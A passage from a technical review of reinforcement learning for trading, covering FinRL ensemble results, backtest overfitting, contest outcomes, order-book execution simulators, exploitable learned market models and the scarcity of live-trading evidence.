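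The other reason is that an ensemble, a group of agents that decide together, requires many training runs. Holzer and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an off-policy method) ten times each on Dow stocks from 2020 to 2023. Returns varied widely from run to run, and those of an ensemble of the three varied about half as much. They support ensembles with Condorcet's theorem on voting. If $n$ traders decide independently and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the majority is right with a probability of about

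$$\Phi\left(\frac{(p-\frac12)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,001 traders who are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Both arguments depend on independence. Agents that learned from the same prices tend to make the same mistakes, and if all 1,001 traders always agreed, the majority would be right only 52% of the time. The trajectories aren't independent either, because they share a price history.

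### What differs between the copies

Holzer and colleagues describe each copy as a different market scenario. Each has its own cash, holdings and random choices of action. To make the agents in an ensemble differ, the team also trained them on stocks outside the test set and shifted each asset's prices by a random amount of up to 1%.

The shift adds almost nothing because it leaves percentage gains unchanged. A stock that goes from $200 to $201 gains 0.5%, and if every price is raised by 1%, it goes from $202 to $203.01 and still gains 0.5%. Holzer and colleagues say that the shift preserves the original price trends. In a physics simulator, by contrast, a 1% change in friction can make a foot slip that would otherwise have held.

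Extra stocks add data, but only as much as exchanges have recorded, and stocks in one market tend to rise and fall together. All the order-book data for training the agent in the 2024 Bitcoin contest came as one recording, which FinRL Contest's *Task 1* lists as a single file.

Wang and colleagues' parallel environments processed 227,213 samples per second on two years of daily prices (505 trading days), equivalent to replaying the whole period about 450 times every second. Holzer and colleagues trained their Bitcoin agents on about 56 hours of data, which their 2,048 environments can cover in under two seconds.

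To see what the extra copies can and can't average out, let $H$ be the price history and $\bar R_N$ the average return of $N$ copies that run the same policy on it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R_N)=\operatorname{Var}_H\big(\mathbb E[R\mid H]\big)+\frac1N\,\mathbb E_H\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid H)\big]$$

The last term is the noise from the agent's random actions, and it shrinks as copies are added. The term before it is the variation from which market history happened to occur, and adding copies does not reduce it. If market history contributes a standard deviation of 15 percentage points to a policy's yearly return and random actions contribute 5, the average return has a standard deviation of 15.8 points with one copy and 15.0 with 2,048.

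The same is true of the gradient estimate. More copies let training find the best policy for those years more precisely, which reduces the error from incomplete training, but they don't reduce the difference between those years and the next ones.

Running more copies helps the agent explore, because some copies hold a stock on a day when others have sold it. But exploration matters less here than in robotics. The agent's orders don't affect the recorded prices, so a program could use those prices to calculate what every possible trade would have earned.

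### The trading results

Holzer and colleagues tested their stock agents on daily prices of the 30 Dow companies from 1 January 2021 to 1 December 2023. The agents trained on 30 days of data, were validated on five days and traded for five days, and then the window moved forward. They compared the agents with the Dow Jones index and a minimum-variance portfolio, which is the mix of stocks whose combined return is expected to vary least.

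| Strategy | Total return | Annual Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 agents | 62.6% | 1.48 | 9.0% |
| Ensemble of 15 agents | 58.8% | 1.33 | 11.3% |
| Ensemble of 30 agents | 46.9% | 1.11 | 12.3% |
| PPO alone | 63.4% | 1.55 | 10.0% |
| DDPG alone | 63.2% | 1.47 | 13.2% |
| SAC alone | 50.6% | 1.27 | 12.0% |
| Minimum-variance portfolio | 13.9% | 0.48 | 14.9% |
| Dow Jones index | 19.0% | 0.47 | 21.9% |

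The paper reports that ensembles raise the Sharpe ratio by up to 0.21 and cut maximum drawdown by up to 4.17 percentage points. These figures compare the three-agent ensemble with the worst single agent on each measure, which was SAC for Sharpe ratio and DDPG for drawdown. PPO alone had a higher Sharpe ratio than any ensemble. Larger ensembles did worse, the opposite of what Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent voters.

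The differences could also be due to chance. The test covers about 2.9 years, so each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.6. The strategies traded the same stocks on the same days, which makes the difference between their ratios more precise than either ratio alone. But even if their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.26, larger than the reported difference of 0.21.

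Chance also largely determines the ensemble's weights, because each agent's weight depends on its Sharpe ratio over only five validation days. A strategy with an excellent annual ratio of 1.5 has a daily ratio of about 0.09, but an estimate from five days has a standard error of about 0.45.

The Bitcoin test covered 45 minutes on the morning of 19 April 2021. The ensembles gained 0.66% and the single agents 0.34% to 0.48%, while a simple rule that sells after a fixed time lost 0.1%. Holding Bitcoin would have gained 0.74%, but with a drawdown of 1.3%, against 0.73% for the ensembles. Ensembles of 3, 9 and 30 agents had identical results, which Holzer and colleagues suggest is because the agents were choosing identical actions.

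All of these results come from backtests, not paper or live trading. They also don't show that speed improved the trading, because Holzer and colleagues didn't train the same agents with fewer environments to see whether returns fell.

### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

Suppose that a team backtests $N$ strategies that have no skill at all, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Some will look good by luck, and the team keeps the best one. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado, who study backtest overfitting, give an approximation for the score that the winner should be expected to show:

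$$\mathbb E\big[\max_n \widehat{SR}_n\big]\approx\sigma\left[(1-g)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+g\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured ratios, about $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ years of data, $g\approx0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 1,000 independent strategies and one year of data, $\sigma$ is 1 and the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 3.09 and 3.38, so

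$$0.423\times3.09+0.577\times3.38\approx3.3$$

The winner has an apparent annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.3, far higher than almost any real fund's, but it will earn nothing on average.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

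Faster training moves a team down this table because the team can train more agents in the same time. Li and colleagues measured 345 minutes to train an agent with the original FinRL library on a server with eight A100 GPUs, while FinRL-Podracer took 10 minutes with 80 GPUs. In a week of continuous training, the original library could train 29 agents and FinRL-Podracer about 1,000. If none of the agents has any skill and the team chooses the best on one year of data, the best apparent Sharpe ratio rises from about 2.1 to 3.3. The true ratio is still zero, so the gap between apparent and real performance grows by more than half.

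The calculation assumes independent trials, but a thousand variants of one agent resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. The inflation also affects only scores on the data the team used to choose the winner, so testing the winner once on untouched data avoids it.

FinRL-Podracer selects agents automatically. It trains ten at once with different settings, and every 800 seconds it keeps the best and starts the next generation from it. In a backtest on minute-by-minute prices from May 2019 to May 2021, the resulting agent had a Sharpe ratio of 2.42, compared with 2.05 for the same system without selection and 1.25 for a fund that tracks the NASDAQ-100. Li and colleagues intended the selection to prevent overfitting, since it stops training when an agent's score drops. But they describe no separate validation period between training and backtest, so it isn't clear which prices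 the selection used. If it used the backtest prices, some of the improvement comes from picking the agent that happened to do best on them.

### Rejecting overfitted agents

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in a paper on cryptocurrency trading that also came out of the FinRL project, treat overfitting as something to test for before deployment. Their method estimates the probability that the best-looking settings won by chance:

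1. Train an agent with each candidate group of settings on ten different splits of the data into training and validation parts.
2. Put the validation returns into a table with one column per group of settings and one row per moment in time.
3. Cut the rows into blocks, take half of the blocks, and find the column that did best there.
4. Check how that column ranks in the other half.
5. Repeat for every way of choosing half the blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of repetitions in which the winner ranks below the middle in the other half.

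If all the settings are worthless, the one that performs best in one half of the data is equally likely to rank above or below the median in the other half, so the probability of overfitting is about 50%. Gort and colleagues rejected agents whose probability exceeded 10%.

Wang and colleagues trained on five-minute prices of ten cryptocurrencies from February to April 2022 and tested from 1 May to 27 June, a period with two market crashes. They report that the best agent that passed lost 35.0%, while an equal split among the ten currencies lost 47.8% and a broad cryptocurrency index lost 50.8%. The method needed this test on later data, but the test covers only eight weeks of a falling market, when keeping part of the money in cash would also have reduced losses.

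Testing 50 groups of settings on ten splits takes 500 training runs, and a team with slow training would be tempted to skip the check. Fast simulation makes the thousand trials possible, but it can also make correcting for them practical, provided that the team counts every trial.

### What happened on later prices

The contests are the best test on unseen data because the organisers scored the agents themselves. The table shows the winning entries' total returns.

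| Contest and test period | Winning entries | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Dow stocks, 25 October to 14 November 2023 | 1.05%, 3.50% and 2.35% | 5.42% |
| 2023, Dow stocks, 15 to 22 November 2023 | −0.03%, 0.04% and −0.05% | 0.80% |
| 2024, Bitcoin, 17 to 19 April 2021 | 0.23% | −7.35% |
| 2025, Bitcoin, the same days | −0.05% | −7.35% |
| 2025, NASDAQ-100 stocks, 2019 to 2023 | 91% to 343% (nine models) | 165% |

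Only the test of 15 to 22 November 2023 used prices that did not exist when the teams submitted their agents. All three winners had returns close to zero over those six trading days, while the Dow rose. Six days are too few to prove that the agents had no skill, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generalising to new market conditions remains a challenge.

The Bitcoin winners beat a falling market, but they did about as well as an agent that never traded. The 2024 winner returned slightly more than 0%, and the 2025 winner slightly less.

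In the 2025 stock task, agents trained on prices from 2013 to 2018 and then traded on historical prices from five later years. Five of the nine winning models beat the NASDAQ-100. One returned 343% but had at one point lost 92% of its value, a loss few real investors would have sat through. The published Sharpe ratios seem to mix daily and annual figures. The index's 0.056 looks like a daily ratio, equivalent to about 0.89 a year, so the leading team's 1.08 is a much smaller advantage over the index than it appears.

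Language models can also leak future information into a backtest. Some 2025 teams used DeepSeek models to rate the tone of news from the test years, and the 2024 contest had a similar task. Its winning entry, based on Meta's Llama 3.2, returned 134% on seven large companies between October 2022 and December 2023, compared with 73% for holding their shares. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, and the DeepSeek models came out later. These models were probably trained on text written after the events they rated, so their backtests would use information that is unavailable in live trading.

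The organisers did not use their fast environments for the daily retraining that Liu and colleagues had recommended. Wang and colleagues explain that frequent retraining would have taken too long and been hard to manage for the 2024 and 2025 tests.

Holzer and colleagues note that publication may also make a powerful agent obsolete immediately, and ask why anyone with a profitable agent would release it when they could trade with it privately. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a team prove its backtest result to a fund without revealing the agent. The fund would then know that the agent had achieved its score, but not how many other agents the team had tried first.

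## Order execution in simulated order books

An investor who wants to sell a large block of shares rarely finds enough buyers at the quoted price. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly risks the price falling for other reasons. Optimal execution is the task of buying or selling a fixed number of shares within a fixed time at the best average price. Traders split the block, called a metaorder, into many small child orders. The simplest schedule, time-weighted average price (TWAP), places equal child orders at regular intervals, and researchers often use it as the baseline for learned agents.

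Market impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause, is a large part of the cost that an execution agent tries to reduce. FinRL's environments leave it out and charge a fixed 0.1% instead. A simulator for execution has to include market impact and therefore model how other traders respond.

### The square-root rule

In many markets, the average impact of a metaorder roughly follows

$$I=Y\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

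where $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ is the market's daily trading volume, $\sigma$ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of a day's price change) and $Y$ is a coefficient near 1. Take $Y=1$ and $\sigma=2\%$. An order of 1% of daily volume moves the price by $2\%\times\sqrt{0.01}=0.2\%$, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An order of 10% moves it by about 63.

These are the price movements by the time the order is complete. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) point out in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* that the price also follows a square root while the order is running. The early pieces therefore trade at better prices, and the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final movement.

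| Order as a share of daily volume | Price movement by the end | Average extra cost | Cost with a flat 0.1% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 basis points | 4 basis points | 10 basis points |
| 1% | 20 basis points | 13 basis points | 10 basis points |
| 10% | 63 basis points | 42 basis points | 10 basis points |

A flat fee of 0.1% is too high for small orders and too low for large ones. If 1% of daily volume is worth $10 million, an order of that size costs about $13,000 and one ten times as large costs about $420,000, compared with $10,000 and $100,000 under the flat fee. An agent trained with the flat fee has no reason to keep its orders small.

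The best evidence for the square-root rule of price impact comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa measured the exponent, which the rule puts at 0.5, for 2,299 combinations of stock and period. It averaged 0.489 with a standard deviation of 0.071. Artificial data that followed the rule exactly gave the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error accounts for nearly all of the variation. The average coefficient was 0.84.

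*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) found an exponent of 0.50 for Apple shares, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This evidence is weaker because it covers one stock and the public data do not identify traders. Vasaikar inferred metaorders from runs of trading in one direction, which can mix several traders' orders. The coefficient was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for this bias.

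The rule describes an average, and a stock with 2% volatility typically moves ten times as far in a day as the 1% order moves it. Bouchaud and colleagues at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management add that researchers typically observe the rule for orders up to about 10% of daily volume, and that its cause is still disputed.

They also stress that impact depends on an order's size and hardly at all on how fast it is executed. Two orders of the same size, one trading at 0.1% of the market's volume and the other at 1%, have about the same impact. A common family of models predicts that the faster order moves the price 3.2 times as far. An agent trained in a simulator built on such a model would learn to trade too slowly.

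### Replaying recorded orders

Suppose 20 shares are for sale at $100 and more than 20 at $101. An agent buys 40 shares, 20 at each price, and the best selling price rises to $101. In a real market, other sellers might then offer more shares at $100, or they might raise their prices. A recording of the market cannot show which, because the agent's order was not in it, and nobody can rerun the same market with the order added. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to explain why replayed data fall short.

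The simplest simulators replay recorded orders and insert the agent's orders among them. *JAX-LOB* (Frey, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this on a GPU. In its simulated order book, a large purchase uses up the waiting sell orders and raises the price, but the later recorded orders arrive as they did in history, whatever the agent has done.

Replayed orders don't respond to an agent's trades. Coletta and colleagues measured the resulting error by comparing a replay with a learned simulator whose orders do respond. In both, a time-weighted average price (TWAP) agent bought heavily for five minutes, making up about 70% of the trading. The price rose further in the replay because nobody replaced the sell orders the agent had filled. After the agent stopped, the replay price quickly returned to its recorded path, while about two-thirds of the peak price impact remained in the learned simulator.

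The replay exaggerated the price impact during the purchase and left out the part that lasts. An agent could learn to buy in bursts and wait for the price to fall back, which might not work in a real market. How much impact should remain is unclear. Coletta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-thirds remains, while Bouchaud and colleagues describe a decay towards zero.

Replay also understates the effect of limit orders, which wait in the book at a stated price. In replay, a large buy order waiting at the best price barely moved the market, although Coletta and colleagues cite research showing that such orders push real prices up.

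Frey and colleagues trained an execution agent on 30-minute windows of trading in Amazon stock. After every 100 recorded messages (new orders, cancellations and trades), the agent chose how many shares to offer at each of four prices, from one that trades immediately to one that may never trade. One minute before the end, the simulator traded any remaining shares at the market price. The agent beat a time-weighted average price (TWAP) strategy during training, but all the training data came from one day, 1 April 2021. The team makes no claim about other days because it had not tested any.

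A follow-up, *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025), added a second learning agent to the replay and used a year of Amazon data, about 400 million orders. One agent executed orders of 600 shares, and the other was a market maker, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell, hoping to earn the difference between the two prices.

The execution agent beat TWAP by up to a fifth of a tick (the smallest price step), which is roughly a tenth of a basis point for a share that costs about $180 and has a one-cent tick. Six hundred shares are a tiny part of Amazon's daily volume, so the experiment tests timing and order placement much more than market impact. The market makers lost about 0.2 ticks on average and learned to trade rarely.

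The execution agent did worse against the learned market maker than against one that followed a standard formula, so even one learning opponent can change the result. All other trading activity in the simulator is replayed from recorded data and cannot adapt to the agent.

### Simulated traders

Another approach fills the market with programmed traders. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) provides training environments built on ABIDES, a simulator in which an exchange and many traders send each other messages. Some traders buy when the price is below their estimate of the share's value, and others follow recent price movements. They can all respond to the agent's orders, but only through fixed rules. Amrouni and colleagues argue that if an agent's trades had no effect on prices, reinforcement learning would be unnecessary.

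Their execution agent had four hours to buy 20,000 shares. Every ten seconds it could place a market or limit order for 50 shares, or wait. It learned to complete the purchase at low cost. The reward occasionally jumped above zero, meaning the agent bought below the starting price, and the team attributes these jumps to rare unrealistic behaviour in the simulated market.

*KineticSim* (Jayakody and Jayakody, 2026) moved simulated traders onto a GPU. Its market collects orders during each step and then trades them all at one price, whereas most stock exchanges match orders continuously. Some traders act at random, some follow the last price change, and the market makers alternate between buying and selling at a fixed distance from the current price. These market makers do not track their holdings, so they never adjust their prices in response to buying too much. Real market makers often make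 this adjustment, which is part of market impact.

Jayakody and Jayakody checked that their program matches other versions of the same model to within 0.1% and solves a small example correctly. These checks show that the program computes its model correctly, but not that the model resembles a market.

The rules that simulated traders follow are hard to fit to real markets because exchange data do not show which trader placed which order. Coletta and colleagues concluded in 2023 that simulators built on such rules were not yet a viable way to evaluate strategies realistically. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) still says they struggle to match the fine detail of real order flow. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose experiments all used the ABIDES simulator, warns that simulator-trained policies often have serious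 trouble in real markets and that developers must keep readjusting the simulator as the market changes.

*Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains and tests its agent on data from the ABIDES market simulator, so a good score shows that the agent has learned to trade in the simulator, but not that it would trade well in a real market.

### What the speed-ups compare

Published speed-ups range from 5 to more than 3,000 times, mostly because the baselines differ. PyMarketSim, listed in the table, is another simulator with programmed traders.

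| Simulator and GPU | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| JAX-LOB, training one agent, A40 | The team's own program on a 32-core processor, with environments run one after another | 7 times (550 against 74 steps per second) |
| JaxMARL-HFT, training one agent of each type, L40S | ABIDES-Gym, PyMarketSim and the team's own CPU version, on 64 cores | 5 to 35 times |
| JaxMARL-HFT, training ten agents of each type, L40S | The team's own CPU version, on 64 cores | 200 to 240 times |
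| KineticSim, simulation only, RTX 5090 | The same model on a single processor core | 3,406 times |
| KineticSim, simulation only, RTX 5090 | The same model written in JAX, on the same GPU | 43 times |

Jayakody and Jayakody did not time their simulator against ABIDES or JAX-LOB, because those match orders continuously. Their largest speedup figure overstates the benefit of a GPU, since the baseline used only one of the CPU's 16 cores.

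Orders within one market have to go through the book in sequence, so JAX-LOB gains speed by running many separate books at once. When those books replay historical data, running more of them adds no new history and no reactions from other traders. Speed could help more directly with simulated traders, because a team could run thousands of markets with different rules and keep the ones that best match real data, much as roboticists use system identification. Anonymous data would still limit how well the team could choose among them.

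### Learned markets and how agents exploit them

A generative model trained on recorded orders can produce the next order from the current state of the market. Coletta and colleagues studied one such model, LOBGAN. Its generator, a neural network, takes a few summary figures for the last 30 seconds, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and outputs an order. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these orders from real ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. An agent's trades affect later orders only by changing the summary figures, so the model cannot respond to anything the figures leave out.

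Coletta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism. A simulated market is realistic in isolation if it has the statistical regularities of real markets when no agent takes part, such as typical gaps between buying and selling prices and occasional extreme price changes. It has interactive realism if it also responds realistically to an agent. A replay of real orders is perfectly realistic in isolation but has no interactive realism, because the orders don't change in response to the agent.

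LOBGAN passed the tests in isolation, but simple strategies could exploit it:

- **Fixed quotes.** A market maker that always offered to buy and sell at the same distance from the best prices made consistent profits. Real market making can pay well, but not with a strategy this simple.
- **A lopsided book.** When more shares were waiting to be bought than sold, LOBGAN tended to raise the price. An agent kept an order to buy 200 shares and a much smaller order to sell. The price rose while it bought, and it sold everything at the end for a profit.
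- **Relative prices.** LOBGAN places each new order at a certain distance from the best current price. By adding one small sell order at a lower price, an agent made all the sell orders that followed cheaper too, and profited from the fall.

A reinforcement learning agent then learned to combine the fixed quotes and the lopsided book, observing only its own holdings and the gap between the best bid and ask prices. This simulator exploitation required no complicated policy.

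The team tried three changes to the model and reran two of the hand-written strategies:

| Version of LOBGAN | Simulated prices with no agent | Lopsided-book strategy | Fixed-quotes strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Similar to real ones | Profit | Profit |
| More summary figures | Slightly more realistic | About broke even | Loss |
| No figure for the balance of the book | Moved more than 20% from the opening price | Lost its control over the price | Slight loss |
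| Balance measured over a random number of price levels | Moved around 10% from the opening price | Substantial loss | Substantial loss |

In these tests, the last version resisted exploitation best but was somewhat less realistic because its prices trended too strongly. The new versions still place orders relative to the best price, and the team left changing this for future work. An agent trained against the new versions might find other faults.

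Coletta and colleagues recommend testing a strategy in several models with different inputs, and they prefer a simulator that makes profit too hard to one that makes it too easy. Other developers add trading costs for the same reason. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) describes a one-basis-point fee that stops a market-making agent from earning through "costless unrealistic round-trips".

Newer generative models imitate order flow much better than older ones. *LOB-Bench* (2025) compared models on a set of tests, including how prices respond to particular events, and found that those that generate orders one at a time, as language models generate words, beat older types. *TradeFM* (2026) reports that its model, trained on billions of US share transactions, reproduces known regularities of returns when run with a simulated exchange. *M3* (2026) describes a similar model and uses it to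 estimate the impact of metaorders.

Most of these tests concern realism in isolation or average responses in recorded data. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the market impact that emerges in generative order-book models. If a model reacts wrongly to large orders, an agent trained in it will learn a policy suited to the wrong trading costs.

With a generative model, each parallel copy of the simulation can produce a market history that never happened, so more copies add variety, unlike copies that replay recorded data. However, all the copies use the same network, so they share its faults.

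### Training for changed markets

An execution agent may fail because the market has changed since its training data were recorded. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) found that many existing methods overfit badly enough to prevent real use. They trace this to market variables that the agent observes but cannot influence, such as past prices, because the recorded data contain few of the huge number of possible combinations. They compress these variables into a short summary, which leaves the policy less detail to memorise.

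Researchers have also borrowed domain randomisation from robotics. In *SAiFE-gym* (2026), an agent supplies funds to an automated market maker, a program common in cryptocurrency trading that sets prices by formula. Each training episode has a random volatility between 0.01 and 0.05 and a random value for a second market parameter, and the agent observes neither.

Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani went further in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an opponent chooses the market conditions that hurt the agent most. If $\xi$ stands for the market conditions, the two approaches look for

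$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\xi\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\quad\text{(randomised)}\qquad\qquad\max_\pi\;\min_\xi\;J(\pi,\xi)\quad\text{(adversarial)}$$

In an invented example, a market maker can quote narrow prices, which earn 10 on a calm day and lose 8 on a volatile one, or wide prices, which earn 4 on a calm day and 2 on a volatile one. If one day in ten is volatile, narrow prices earn 8.2 on average and wide prices 3.8, so randomised training favours narrow prices. Adversarial training favours wide prices, because their worst result is a gain of 2 rather than a loss of 8. The adversarial agent gives up more than half of the average profit to avoid losing money on volatile days.

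Spooner and Savani report large benefits from training against a strategic opponent. Their market is a simple mathematical model, and the opponent can change only three of its parameters. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) extends the method to markets where orders arrive in clusters and the agent's trades move the price. According to the paper, adversarial training can make an agent more robust to a wrong model than training in fixed or randomly drawn markets.

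Micheli and Monod (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Optimal Execution Strategies*, trained an execution agent in a model where the price impact of its trades fades over time. The agent came close to the best possible strategy and adapted when the model's parameters drifted. As in the other robust-training studies, only the parameters of a known set of equations changed. A real market can also change in ways the equations leave out, for example when competitors notice a pattern in the agent's orders.

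### Live trading

Coletta and colleagues call live trading the ultimate test of a strategy, but it is rarely feasible for academics and can be expensive even for firms. They tested their own agents only in simulation, as did Frey, Mohl, Amrouni and their respective colleagues. Published live results for reinforcement learning in order execution are hard to find. Firms have little reason to publish successes or failures, so the scarcity of published results does not show whether the agents work.

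Small savings are also hard to measure. With 2% daily volatility, an order that takes a full day has a random price movement of about 200 basis points. To show that an agent saves 2 basis points compared with a known cost, with a result two standard errors from zero, a firm needs

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times200}{2}\right)^2=40{,}000\ \text{orders}$$

If each order takes one hour of a 6.5-hour trading day, about 6,000 orders are enough. A large broker can collect that many and randomly assign each one to the old or the new method, but a university team usually can't.

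Firms also have the data that could show which kind of simulator to trust. Coletta and colleagues suggest running agents with a known live trading record in the simulator and checking whether they earn similar profits there. This would be like a paired benchmark in robotics. Without published results of this kind, outsiders can't tell whether savings in a replay, a simulated crowd of traders or a generative model carry over to a real exchange, or which of the three ranks strategies most accurately.
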